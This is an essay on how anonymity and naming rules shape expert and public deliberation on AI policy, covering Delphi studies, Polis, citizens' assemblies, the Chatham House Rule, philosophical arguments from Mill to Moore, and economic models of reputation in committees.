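# Anonymous or named: how identity rules affect expert and public deliberation on AI policy

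## Who knows whose name: the processes and the terms

Governments, AI companies and researchers often consult outside experts and ordinary citizens on questions such as which AI risks to tackle first, which uses to permit and how a chatbot should behave. They use surveys, online platforms, expert panels and assemblies of residents. Each consultation has an identity rule, which sets who may learn that a person took part and what that person said. Organisers who withhold names usually hope for franker answers and less deference to well-known colleagues, while those who disclose them want speakers to stand behind their views and outsiders to see who shaped the result.

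Two recent exercises show how widely these processes differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophic harm within five years. The experts entered their probabilities in a survey, and the team published only aggregate results. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the think tank New America's page for an event about the assembly. Residents who wanted a proposal to survive had to defend it in person in front of the other residents.

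Both exercises made some participants' names public. The published study lists many of the 272 experts as authors, so readers know who much of the panel was, but not what any individual estimated. New America listed one assembly member as a speaker at the public event, so outsiders can tell that this person took part, but not which recommendations he or she voted for.

### Colleagues, organisers and the public

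Calling a process anonymous doesn't specify who is kept from knowing the participants' names. It may be the other participants, the organisers or the public, and a rule can withhold names from any one of these groups while the others know them. Medical researchers have had to be precise about this because they are the heaviest users of the Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds, see each other's unattributed answers and may revise their own. Khodyakov (2023) found that nearly two-thirds of the published articles on the method are in medical journals.

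Delphi studies differ in who knows the panellists' identities. By the definition in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a 2023 review, panellists should not know who else is taking part, though the researchers do. *Developing a set of key principles for care planning*, the protocol for a survey about care homes, calls its design "quasi-anonymous". Panellists cannot see who gave which answer, but members of the project's own group can, and panellists who finish both rounds choose whether the publication will thank them by name. *Defining and measuring multimorbidity in primary care in Singapore* used a stricter design. One team member sent the invitations and knew who the respondents were, while the rest of the team could not tell whose judgements they were reading. This comes close to verified anonymity, in which someone checks that each participant is real and eligible while the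 answers stay unattributed.

An identity rule can cover membership, attribution or both. A published membership list discloses who took part, while attribution ties a particular statement or vote to a particular person. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) set out the basic features of Delphi and required only that organisers pass opinions to the group without saying whose they were. Under that wording, panellists could know who else was on the panel. The 2023 review rules this out. Two teams can therefore both report an anonymous Delphi study when one hid only who made each statement and the other hid membership as well. This difference matters because deference to authority may persist without names if panellists can see institutional affiliations, as the 2026 article *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* points out about otherwise anonymous panels.

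Anonymous elicitation means collecting judgements so that neither the other participants nor the public can tell who gave which answer, though the organisers may know. Named deliberation means discussion among people who know each other's identities, whether or not outsiders learn who took part or who said what.

### How each process works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the Delphi study in the 1950s. Organisers choose a panel and send every member the same questionnaire. Members answer alone, often giving reasons. The organisers then calculate the group's typical answer and the spread of answers, remove the names from the comments, and send this summary back with the next round of the questionnaire. Members may then change their answers or keep them. After the last round, the organisers report a statistical group answer, usually a median or mean with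 some measure of disagreement.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, justified these steps by the failings of ordinary meetings: dominant individuals sway the group, much of the talk is irrelevant, and members feel pressure to conform. He wrote that the person who talks most has the most influence, though there is "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, add that an anonymous panellist may raise an unpopular idea, or change position between rounds without losing face.

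Anonymity in a Delphi panel prevents members from talking to each other. Khodyakov points out that panellists often want to know something about the others and to discuss disagreements directly. Researchers created the modified Delphi for that reason. In the related RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, 7 to 15 medical experts each rate a procedure alone on a scale from 1 to 9. They then meet, see a summary of the first ratings, discuss it, and rate again individually. Members' status can influence the discussion but not the first ratings. The nominal group technique drops anonymity. Members write down ideas in silence, take turns reading them out one at a time, discuss them, and then rank them individually. Its designers also wanted to restrain domineering members, and used a facilitator and a strict order of steps to do so. MacFarlane and Zierhut think its success at this depends largely on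 the facilitator.

Online opinion platforms let much larger groups exchange views without attribution. The best known is Polis, an open-source program first developed in 2012. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in detail in *Polis*. A moderator posts a question and usually a few opening statements. Participants see other people's statements one at a time, in semi-random order, and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements (fewer than 140 characters, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* page), but they cannot reply to anyone. The designers left out reply threads to make it harder for individuals to drag a conversation off topic.

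The software then turns votes into a map. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, in a grid with one row per participant and one column per statement. It drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements and fills the remaining gaps with each statement's average. A standard technique for compressing many variables into a few, principal components analysis, places everyone on a two-dimensional plane, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into between two and five opinion groups. For each statement the software estimates the share of each group that agrees:

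P = (1 + A) / (2 + N)

Here N is the number of people in the group who voted on the statement and A is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. Multiplying P across all the groups gives a consensus score. If there are two groups, each with many votes, a statement supported by 80 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other scores about 0.08, while a statement with 55 per cent support in both scores about 0.30. A large group therefore cannot give a statement a high score by numbers alone. In a 2015 consultation on whether Uber should operate in Taiwan, the 1,238 participants who remained after filtering split into a group for Uber and a group against, but both strongly favoured compulsory liability insurance.

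This arithmetic doesn't need names, but it does need each row of the grid to be one person, which makes the identity rule unclear. Small and colleagues describe people as taking part "anonymously" by logging in with a Facebook or Twitter account, or through an organiser's own website, which can attach outside identity data to the votes. Either kind of login may reveal a good deal to whoever runs the system, even when other participants learn nothing.

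A citizens' assembly works face to face. Organisers choose residents by lottery, adjusting the final selection to match the population on census characteristics. Members study briefing material, then hear and question experts and advocates, some of whom they pick themselves. They alternate between small groups and full sessions, with facilitators making sure that everyone gets to speak. Members then agree on recommendations, whose wording they control. *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, a 2020 OECD chapter by Chwalisz, recommends at least four full days in person unless organisers can justify fewer.

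An alignment assembly is harder to classify, because the term names a purpose. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, began piloting such assemblies in 2023. Its *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* explains that "alignment" means bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assemblies" means bringing regular people together, online or across a country. The pilots listed on the group's *Alignment Assemblies* page had different partners and uses. One with OpenAI produced a ranking of the AI risks that most concern the US public, for use in testing and releasing models. Another, with Anthropic, had about a thousand Americans help write principles for training a model. Taiwan's digital ministry was also a partner, and Taiwan held a further assembly in 2024. The identity rule depends on the tool the organisers pick, so it can't be inferred from the term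 alone.

Governments more often turn to an appointed expert panel. An authority picks the members, usually announces them, and receives a joint report. The consensus conference, which the US National Institutes of Health first held in 1977, is a well-documented version. Experts present the evidence to a panel in a public forum, where the audience may ask questions and offer opinions, and the panel then writes its statement in private. Readers can learn who sat on the panel and what it concluded, but not which members disagreed over which sentences.

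Much policy discussion happens under the Chatham House Rule, which originated in 1927 at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. Participants may use what they hear but, in the institute's wording, may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of anyone else present. When a conversation is on the record, listeners may quote a source by name, and when it is off the record, they may not publish the information at all. Chatham House intends the Rule for meetings where loyalty to an employer, a party or a government might otherwise constrain people, according to its *Code of conduct*. Everyone in the room still knows who is talking, so the Rule does not hide a junior official's disagreement from a minister who is present.

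The Rule covers who took part as well as what was said. AEA's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a handout for an ammonia-energy conference, states that organisers may name speakers when publicising a meeting, but nobody should circulate the list of participants beyond those taking part. Compliance depends on trust and sanctions. Chatham House can expel a member for a serious breach, but it disclaims responsibility for breaches at events run by others.

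| Process | Fellow participants learn | Organisers learn | The public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Answers and reasons without names; in some designs, who is on the panel | Usually who gave each answer; in strict designs one coordinator holds the names | Group statistics; members' names if the organisers publish them |
| Modified Delphi with a meeting | Ratings without names, then who argues what | Usually everything | Group result, often with a list of members |
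| Polis | Statements and voting patterns without names | Depends on the login | Opinion groups and vote shares |
| Citizens' assembly | Who is present and who says what | Who is present and much of what they say | Recommendations; members' names afterwards, with consent |
| Alignment assembly | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Usually a collective result |
| Appointed expert panel | Who says what | Who says what | Members' names and a joint report |
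| Meeting under the Chatham House Rule | Who says what | Who says what | Content, with no speaker or attendee identified |

### Names in private, names afterwards

Sorting these processes into anonymous and named would lose most of the detail in the table. An organiser can also change the rule from one step to the next. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) observe in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* that people who have met and argued in person can still vote by an electronic device that keeps their choices separate from their names. They therefore advise health researchers to report who was offered anonymity at each step and how it was protected.

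The OECD's principles for citizens' assemblies are a good example of a mixed rule, because expert witnesses speak on camera while the members stay anonymous to the public during the process. The OECD drew its eleven principles from close to 300 cases and practitioners' advice. Organisers should publish the agendas, the briefing documents, the method of random selection, the source of funding, and recordings of the people who present evidence. But small-group discussions should be private, and organisers may publish members' names only after the process has ended and with their consent.

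Chwalisz gives two reasons for anonymity. It spares members unwanted media attention and harassment, and it protects the result by keeping members independent, so that interest groups and activists cannot bribe or lobby them. The second reason explains the timing, because a list of members is much more useful to a lobbyist while the members are still deciding than after they have reported. An angry reader can still look up and harass a member years later, which is presumably why consent matters even at the end.

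Although members deliberate face to face, the principles also call for them to evaluate the process in an anonymous survey, including whether they had enough time to learn and whether the facilitators were independent. A member might criticize a facilitator on an unsigned form but not in person.

### Who answers for what

People who object to anonymity often appeal to accountability, but they use the word in different senses. It can mean that speakers must answer to others for the reasons behind their views, that a panel must answer for its report, or that a public authority must respond to the recommendations it asked for.

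Critics of Delphi usually object that participants are not accountable for what they say. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a 2011 review, reports the criticism that this makes the validity of the final consensus doubtful. Logullo and colleagues also accept that anonymity may be undesirable where people ought to answer for their votes. The criticism has force, but it is narrower than it sounds, because panellists can attack each other's written reasons in the next round. They cannot, however, press whoever wrote a reason for a reply, or remember next year who got it wrong.

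Members of an appointed panel sign a joint report and can be questioned about it, even if no outsider learns how each member argued. Similarly, the experts who signed the study by Saeri and colleagues as authors share responsibility for the paper without having to defend their own probability estimates in public.

The OECD uses "accountability" to mean the duty of the authority that commissions an assembly. The authority should publicly commit to responding to the recommendations or acting on them, and then report on progress. This duty is almost independent of the identity rule. For example, a ministry can promise a reasoned reply to an unattributed survey or ignore an assembly whose members have all appeared on television.

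### Four ways to judge an identity rule

Candour means saying what one believes, including doubts and unpopular views. Because nobody can observe a belief directly, the best available test randomly assigns similar people to give signed or unsigned answers and compares what they say. More dissent or more admitted uncertainty in the unsigned group would suggest, but not prove, that signing makes people less candid. Being watched can produce a conformity effect, a shift towards the expected or majority view, but it can also produce a discipline effect, meaning better preparation or more careful reasoning. The unsigned group might therefore answer differently because its members thought less. Questions with known answers help to separate the two effects, but forecasts about AI in 2030 cannot be checked yet. Unsigned answers may also be insincere. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* warns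 that Delphi panellists may endorse whatever seems professionally proper, even against their own view.

The status effect is the extra weight a view gets because of who holds it, regardless of its merits. An experimenter can measure it by showing readers the same argument under a famous name, an obscure name or no name, and comparing how much they change their views. A real committee following its most senior member is weaker evidence of the effect, because that member may be right.

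Legitimacy can be normative or perceived. Normative legitimacy is a process's right to shape decisions, which no survey can establish. An observer can check whether a process meets a stated condition, such as selection by lottery or published evidence, but someone still has to argue that the condition is the right one. Perceived legitimacy is people's willingness to accept the result. Surveys can help measure this, especially surveys of people who took no part and whose side lost. Participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute, because having spent several weekends on the process may incline them to approve of it.

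Manipulability is how easily an interested party can change the result by adding fake participants, pressuring real ones, or controlling the questions and summaries. Useful measures would include how many false accounts it takes to push a statement to the top of a Polis consensus list, or how many members someone would have to bribe to reverse an assembly's vote. Researchers can test the first on simulated or copied data. Manipulation by the people running the process is harder to measure. Small and colleagues admit that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators" who do not remove statements in a way that biases the outcome, and the organisers of a Delphi study similarly decide what goes into the summary that everyone reads before revising their answers. Checking participants' identities does not stop moderators or organisers from biasing the result. A lack of reported fraud is also weak evidence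 that none occurred, unless somebody looked for it.

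## The philosophical arguments for naming and for hiding speakers

### Voting as a public duty

The best-known argument for naming people comes from a dispute about elections. Britain adopted the secret ballot only in 1872. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had once favoured it, but he changed his mind around 1860. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued roughly as follows:

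1. A vote gives the voter power over other people.
2. Nobody has a right to such power for his own benefit, so voters hold it in trust for the public.
3. The public is entitled to see how voters use that trust, and voters who expect to be seen use it better.
4. Voters should therefore vote openly, unless openness would do more harm than secrecy.

Mill compared the voter to a juror, whose verdict has nothing to do with personal wishes. He thought a secret ballot teaches voters that they may choose however they please, while an open vote makes them work out beforehand what they would say if challenged, which encourages conduct "of which at least some decent account can be given". The challengers needn't be wise, because people who must defend themselves against a hostile public look for firmer grounds. Mill accepted secret ballots in private clubs, where members voting on an applicant are only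 choosing their own company.

Mill also allowed exceptions in politics. Where a few powerful people can punish voters, openness makes voters answerable to those few, and he thought the late Roman republic had needed the secret ballot for this reason. But he judged that English landlords and employers were losing their power over voters, and that voters' own selfishness had become the greater danger.

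His conclusion therefore depends on an estimate of two risks, and people who shared much of his outlook estimated them differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), his father, James Mill, also called the vote a trust but saw no harm in secrecy. Jeremy Bentham weighed both risks and decided that secrecy generally suits elections. The entry adds two reasons to keep the ballot secret even where coercion is rare: coercion falls hardest on those who depend most on others, and once it has become common, it may be too late to bring secrecy back.

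The comparison with jurors also gives a reason to doubt Mill's argument. Jurors hold as serious a trust as any voter, yet juries normally deliberate in private, and hardly anyone infers that jurors may decide as they please. They have to answer to each other in the jury room. So even if people who hold power for others must justify its use to someone, it doesn't follow that each must do so by name to everyone.

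The strength of Mill's argument also depends on what organisers ask. People surveyed about how they would like a chatbot to address them are stating preferences, so they are in much the same position as Mill's club members. His argument is stronger when the question is whether police should use AI to identify suspects, because respondents are then judging how the state should treat other people.

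### What voters can defend to their friends

In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), Brennan and Pettit revived Mill's case without his assumption that secret voters follow their own interests. They distinguished voting for the outcome one wants, all things considered (the preference ideal), from voting for what one judges best for everybody (the judgement ideal). They argued that in a large election even a selfish person has almost no selfish reason to vote either way. If a voter would be $12,000 better off under one candidate and has a 1 in 12,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, voting for that candidate is worth one dollar to them. A prejudice, a passing mood or the wish to be on the winning side can easily outweigh so small an expected gain.

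Brennan and Pettit wanted to use people's desire for social approval to counter these influences. If friends may find out how someone voted and ask why, the voter will want a choice they can defend. Friends with different interests won't accept the voter's own financial gain as a reason, so it is safest to vote for what one can honestly argue is good for everyone. Under the modest reform they had in mind, several voters would enter the polling station together and each would go to the booth for their chosen candidate, but nobody would record individual votes.

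Brennan and Pettit confined the argument to large electorates in pluralistic societies without serious intimidation, and named Northern Ireland as a place that probably still needed secrecy. Consultations on AI often fall outside these limits. In an assembly of 41 people, if the other 40 are each equally likely to vote either way, a member has about a one in eight chance of casting the deciding vote. For a member with the same $12,000 stake in the outcome, that vote is worth about $1,500. This gives members a real selfish reason to vote one way, which strengthens the case for making their votes public, but it also makes them worth bribing. Brennan and Pettit dismissed bribery because no single vote in a mass election is worth the price and there are too many to buy, but in this assembly a briber would need at most 21.

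The pluralism condition matters just as much for experts. One objection to open voting is that people will copy their acquaintances' opinions. Brennan and Pettit replied that someone with varied acquaintances would find this difficult and would soon be caught, but they made an exception for closed, homogeneous communities. A specialist whose employer, co-authors and grant reviewers all share an outlook may belong to such a community. Attributing that person's answers could produce conformity instead of the discipline Brennan and Pettit hoped for.

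### Hypocrisy and consistency

Panels and assemblies spend most of their time talking, and an audience may affect speech differently from votes. In *Deliberation and Constitution Making*, Elster (1998) argued that an audience improves what people say even when it doesn't improve their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument in two steps. First, listeners expect speakers to appeal to general principles and dislike open self-interest, so a selfish speaker has to find a public-spirited argument and can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient without looking opportunistic. Second, people find it uncomfortable to say one thing and believe another, so some will come to believe arguments they first made insincerely. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" and expected it to produce fairer outcomes on average.

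A company representative might tell a public hearing that outside testing of AI models protects everyone, but support it mainly because the tests would cost a rival more. If the company later builds a model that needs the same tests, its representative will have trouble asking for an exemption.

The argument works only if the audience dislikes selfish reasons and can recognise them. A trade union's members, for example, may want their negotiator to fight openly for their side. The encyclopedia entry cites Nina Eliasoph's finding that activists spoke of justice and the common good in private but used more self-interested arguments in public. Daniel Naurin found a similar pattern among industry lobbyists in the European Union.

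Pressure to stay consistent can also discourage people from changing their minds. James Madison defended the secrecy of the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 by arguing that members who had committed themselves publicly would have felt obliged to maintain their positions, whereas in private they kept an opinion only as long as they found it convincing. An honest expert can stick to a bad forecast under the same pressure that keeps Elster's hypocrite to a fair principle. Elster thought that full publicity encourages grandstanding, and he recommended that constitution-makers work in closed committees before debating in open session.

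### Protection from punishment and from reputation

The main argument for hiding speakers starts from the exception that Mill allowed. People who expect to be punished for expressing their views will keep quiet or say something they don't believe, so organizers who want to hear their real views must keep their names from anyone able to punish them.

The political theorist Alfred Moore, in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation* (2018), discusses what Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification", in which people misstate their private views to fit what they take to be public opinion. An unpopular view may then disappear because nobody hears the evidence for it. Or people may continue to hold it privately until it suddenly becomes public, which is how Kuran explains the rapid collapse of Soviet socialism. A government that relied on signed opinions might be similarly surprised by how little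 support its AI policy had.

This argument justifies hiding names only from people who can retaliate. A Delphi coordinator who knows every panellist's name is no threat to a junior researcher, unless the coordinator also awards grants or lets the names leak. Anonymity also protects people who have no good reason to hide. Moore cites Danielle Allen's point that listeners can't judge a speaker's interests or biases without knowing who is speaking, so paid commenters can pose as ordinary citizens.

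Another argument for anonymity is based on equality. Christoph Martin Wieland, who published a magazine of the German Enlightenment, held that the most obscure person has as much right to speak as the president of the academy, provided he has something clever to say. The reasoning is that an argument is equally good whoever makes it, so organisers should remove names to keep a speaker's status from affecting how people judge the argument.

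This is convincing for arguments that readers can check, such as a mathematical proof or a criticism of how someone designed a test. But experts also ask people to take their word for things. Suppose a panellist writes that an AI model gave useful help with a dangerous biological experiment, but can't publish the details. Readers must then decide whether to trust the panellist, and it helps to know whether he or she is a virologist or works for a competitor. Organisers can supply such facts without giving a name, but the more they supply, the more they bring back the status effect and the easier it becomes to guess who wrote the comment.

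### Playing to the crowd

Simone Chambers's "Behind Closed Doors" (2004) is about the quality of the reasons people give in public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that publicity can improve these reasons in two ways. Speakers have to find the best reasons they can (the "Socratic" effect), and those reasons must appeal to the public interest and be acceptable to a wide audience (the "democratic" effect). But a speaker who needs broad support may find that a shallow or manipulative reason, which Chambers calls "plebiscitary", wins more of it than a careful one. Publicity can therefore lead speakers to give worse reasons, even if those reasons sound more public-spirited.

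For example, a member of a panel on AI companions for teenagers might say on camera that no risk to a child is acceptable, but in a closed meeting discuss which restrictions would prevent serious harm and which would only frustrate lonely teenagers. Chambers acknowledges that a closed meeting also makes it easier to argue for a narrow interest.

Closed groups may also settle on shallow reasons, according to the encyclopedia entry, because their members still need reasons that everyone can accept. Pitseys, in *Por que o ideal deliberativo justifica a publicidade* ("Why the deliberative ideal justifies publicity"), examined Belgium's state reform negotiations of 2010–2011. He accepts that publicity can encourage crowd-pleasing and conformity, but argues that nobody can prove this is worse than the effects of deliberating in private. Kogelmann (2021), in *Secret Government*, favours closed deliberation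 among legislators, but only with outside mechanisms to hold them accountable and a special method of choosing who takes part.

Even if Chambers is right, her argument supports private discussion more than it supports hiding who took part or why they reached their conclusion. A panel can talk in private and then publish its reasons under its members' names. Members would not have to perform for an audience, and readers would judge a text that the members had time to think about.

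Organisers can also use different rules in sequence. Bentham described how the Polish Permanent Council, in the late eighteenth century, held an open vote and then a secret vote on the same question. Vermeule, in *Open-Secret Voting*, suggests that this kind of double vote could be useful for democracies. If many members of an AI panel backed a proposal openly and then opposed it in secret, the chair would have good reason to suspect pressure, but the totals alone wouldn't show which vote was wiser.

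### What a lasting pseudonym keeps

In all these arguments, a speaker is either named or nameless. Moore thinks this leaves out a useful possibility, and he distinguishes three aspects of identity to explain why.

Traceability is how easily someone, such as a platform's owner or a security service, can link a remark to a real person. Durability is how hard it is to change identity within one forum. Connectedness is how far remarks reach other parts of the speaker's life, where family, colleagues or employers may see them. A real-name Facebook account used to comment on the news has all three. A registered user's permanent pseudonym may be traceable and durable but unconnected. Identities on the message board 4chan often last for a single conversation or even a single comment, and are usually neither durable nor connected.

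Durability matters because exchanging arguments takes more than one turn. Suppose a participant called Heron claims on Monday that outside tests of AI models are worthless, and on Wednesday cites an outside test to show that a model is safe. The others can point out the contradiction and ask for an explanation, and they will notice if Heron doesn't reply. Moore calls this communicative accountability, and it doesn't require Heron's real name. If all the messages were unsigned, nobody could tell that one person had written both. If participants could change names at will, Heron could escape a poor reputation by coming back as Osprey a minute later.

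Connectedness allows another kind of accountability, in which people compare what someone says with what they do elsewhere, such as how a legislator votes. Mill wanted voters to face this kind of accountability. But Moore argues that people who talk under their real names with others who know them tend to avoid conflict and rarely ask each other to justify their views. A lasting pseudonym lets participants challenge each other without facing consequences at work or at home.

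Separating traceability from the other two also helps address abuse. Moore discusses two Yale law students who sued in 2007 after classmates attacked them anonymously on a message board. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum partly blames anonymity for such attacks. Moore replies that a platform could record its users' real names, hide them from other users, and give them to the authorities when someone breaks the law, a system close to verified anonymity.

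Applied to the processes used for AI policy, Moore's distinctions give the following picture.

| Arrangement | Can others hold speakers to earlier remarks? | Do remarks follow speakers elsewhere? | Can anyone trace the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forum with real names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting pseudonym, with the real name on file | Yes | Not unless someone guesses the name | Yes, whoever holds the file |
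| Disposable pseudonyms | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Typical Delphi study | No | No | Usually, the organisers |
| Polis | No | No | Depends on the login |
| Meeting under the Chatham House Rule | Yes, during the meeting | Not if everyone obeys the Rule | Yes, the people present |

The typical Delphi study gives up more accountability than it needs to. Organisers could give each panellist the same number in every round, so that the others could ask why Panellist 14 had dropped an objection. But each new comment would make Panellist 14 easier to identify. In a small field, colleagues may recognise a well-known researcher's favourite arguments by the third round and start deferring to that researcher again.

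The evidence for pseudonyms is suggestive at best. Moore and two colleagues studied 50 million comments posted on the Huffington Post, a news site, between January 2013 and January 2015. During that period the site moved from easily replaced accounts to verified accounts with pseudonyms, and then to Facebook accounts. Offensive language declined throughout, but most of the decline came with the move to verified pseudonyms. After the move to Facebook, insults aimed at "you" became more frequent again, and users replied less to each other and more to the article. Because the site made these changes one after another, shifts in who was commenting and what news they were discussing may explain some of the difference. The move to Facebook also allowed comments to appear on users' own pages, so names were not the only thing that changed.

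Disqus, a company that runs comment sections, found in data on 60 million users that readers gave pseudonymous comments the highest ratings. But readers may rate a comment highly because they agree with it. Moore calls the available studies "far from decisive" and thinks moderation probably matters more than identity rules.

Pseudonyms don't remove every kind of pressure either. Moore retells a story from Wolfgang Leonhard, who in the early 1940s attended a Comintern school in Russia where students had to use false names, which didn't protect them from the school itself. Leonhard met a boy he already knew, who talked eagerly until he remembered the rule. After giving his new Party name, the boy became hesitant and chose his words very carefully.

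### Who owes the public an account

Mill derived the duty to answer to others from having power over them, so the duty should vary with how much power people have and on whose behalf they use it. Lever, in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, objects that Mill's view fits badly with democratic ideas about the different powers and responsibilities of voters and representatives. Constituents need to know how their representative voted to decide whether to re-elect them, but nobody has a similar need to know how a neighbour voted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this difference doesn't fully explain why most democracies hide citizens' votes but publish legislators' votes. Citizens' choices also affect other people, and lobbyists can use a legislator's record to apply pressure just as constituents can.

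A citizen chosen by lottery has no constituents and usually only gives advice, so Mill's premise about power applies weakly. It would apply much more strongly if a government had promised to enact whatever an assembly decided. When an assembly only advises, the main duty to explain a decision falls on the authority that accepts or rejects the advice. Members still owe each other reasons, and dozens of strangers from different backgrounds may be enough of an audience for Elster's mechanism to work without cameras. A member who works for an affected company should tell the organisers, but that doesn't require publishing everyone's votes.

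An independent scientist doesn't speak for others either, but people often have to take a scientist's word, so they need to know about the scientist's relevant expertise, research funding and shareholdings. The organisers of an unattributed survey can collect these declarations and report the answers of people with and without industry money separately. This is less useful when a conclusion depends on one person's claim. A scientist on a panel that can block an AI model is closer to Mill's trustee, and has a stronger duty to give reasons under his or her own name.

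Whether to name a company employee depends on the capacity in which he or she is speaking. A spokesperson presents the employer's position, has an obvious interest in it, and risks little by defending it, so nearly all the arguments above favour naming that person and the company. If the same employee reports that colleagues skipped a safety test, the risk of retaliation is serious and the case for hiding the name is strong. The employee may still have a grudge or a job offer from a competitor, so someone trustworthy should check the person's job and motives before passing on the claim. If only four people worked on the test, the employer may be able to identify who complained from a job title alone. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) defends a general view along these lines, in which qualified duties of transparency exist alongside qualified permissions to act behind closed doors.

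## What models of reputation predict about secret and open committees

Mill expected people to choose more carefully when others could see their votes, while Madison expected them to stick to what they had said in public. Economists study both effects with mathematical models of career concerns, meaning people's interest in what outsiders think of their ability. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, explains that a reputation for expertise may bring a member a better job later or may simply be pleasant to have. In most of these models, members face no threats or harassment and just want to look competent. The models show when that wish improves their decisions and when it harms them.

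### Working harder

Bengt Holmström's model is the usual starting point. A person's results depend on ability, effort and luck. Outsiders see the results and use them to estimate ability, so the person works harder to make the results look good. How much harder depends on how far a new result will shift the outsiders' estimate. Let h stand for the precision of what they already know about the person (the inverse of its variance), and e for the precision of one result as a sign of ability. In their next estimate, the new result has a weight of

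e / (h + e)

The full formula adds similar, discounted weights for later periods. Suppose h and e are both 1 for a newcomer, so a new result has a weight of 0.50. If greater openness raises e to 2, the weight rises to about 0.67. For a veteran with h = 9, the same change raises the weight only from 0.10 to about 0.18. Openness therefore strengthens the incentive to work harder for both, but more for the newcomer.

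Hansen and his co-authors treat effort on an expert committee as the time members spend studying the subject before a meeting. Disclosure should therefore make members prepare more, which is called the discipline effect, and the effect should be larger among those who have not yet established a reputation.

### Acting on the more impressive hunch

Members must also decide whether to act on what they know, and that decision depends on what outsiders can see. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2004) shows that letting outsiders see an expert's choice can do harm even when letting them see how it turned out does good.

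One of his examples involves a fund manager who must buy shares either in large, established companies or in small technology firms. Each does better half the time. Half of all managers are good, but managers don't know which kind they are. A good manager always recognises a technology boom and guesses at other times, while a bad manager always guesses. Good managers therefore have a hunch in favour of technology 75 per cent of the time and bad ones 50 per cent. Having that hunch raises the chance that a manager is good from 1/2 to 3/5, while the opposite hunch lowers it to 1/3.

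If investors see only whether the fund did well, managers do best by following their hunches, which are right 5/8 of the time. Now suppose investors can also see which shares the manager bought, and expect managers to follow their hunches. Their estimates of the chance that the manager is good are:

| Manager bought | Technology did better | Established companies did better |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2/3 | 1/2 |
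| Established companies | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying technology never makes a manager look worse to investors and sometimes makes them look better, so a manager with the opposite hunch will buy it too, and the investors' assumption fails. Because every manager makes the same choice, investors can no longer tell good managers from bad ones, and the choice is right only half the time.

This happens only if one hunch makes a manager look much better than the other. If good managers also recognised the other periods at least three times in four, they would follow their hunches even when investors were watching, and investors would learn more about the managers. The effect of an audience therefore depends heavily on what it finds impressive. An expert speaking to people worried about AI may gain most by spotting a danger that others have missed, while one speaking to sceptical engineers may gain most by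 dismissing it. Either could give the impressive answer regardless of the evidence.

Faking a hunch is riskier when outsiders will soon find out who was right. Prat therefore recommends keeping a decision private until its results are visible, and points out that Swedish citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the authorities have implemented it. An AI panel could similarly publish its members' forecasts for 2030 under their names in 2031. But many questions about AI, such as whether a ban prevented a disaster, may never have a clear answer.

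Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that letting the public see the results of decisions can make those decisions worse when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI model could help someone build a weapon. An expert who wants to be right as often as possible will call the model safe, even though being wrong could be catastrophic.

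### United fronts

Outsiders can also compare a committee's members with each other. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) explain in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* that able people tend to agree because their judgements follow the facts. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one member isn't very able, so all the members have a reason to hide their disagreements.

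Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, model committee members who share information before they vote, and who care both about the decision and about seeming well informed. They find that such committees show a united front to the public, and that concern for reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive. If a committee would normally drop an established policy only when its members had separately found good reasons to, outsiders who see it drop the policy will infer that the members agreed and are therefore probably competent. This gives the committee an incentive to drop the policy on weaker evidence. The same incentive might partly explain a unanimous call for a surprising new AI rule, but readers of a joint report could not tell whether it did.

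Publishing a committee's transcripts may only move its disagreements elsewhere. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (2008), Swank, Swank and Visser predict that expert committees required to meet in public will hold private pre-meetings.

### Voting against expectations

Members are most inclined to conform when they don't know how competent they are. In Levy's model, however, members do know, and in open votes they go against the expected answer too often. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, explain that competent members do this to set themselves apart from incompetent ones. A member with no private information would normally go along with the expected answer, so an unexpected vote suggests that the member has some.

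When votes are secret, outsiders judge every committee member by the group's decision. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) finds that members then reinforce any bias in the voting rule. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often, making it even harder to pass. Open voting removes this effect, and reforms pass more often. In Levy's model, however, secrecy combined with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than open voting.

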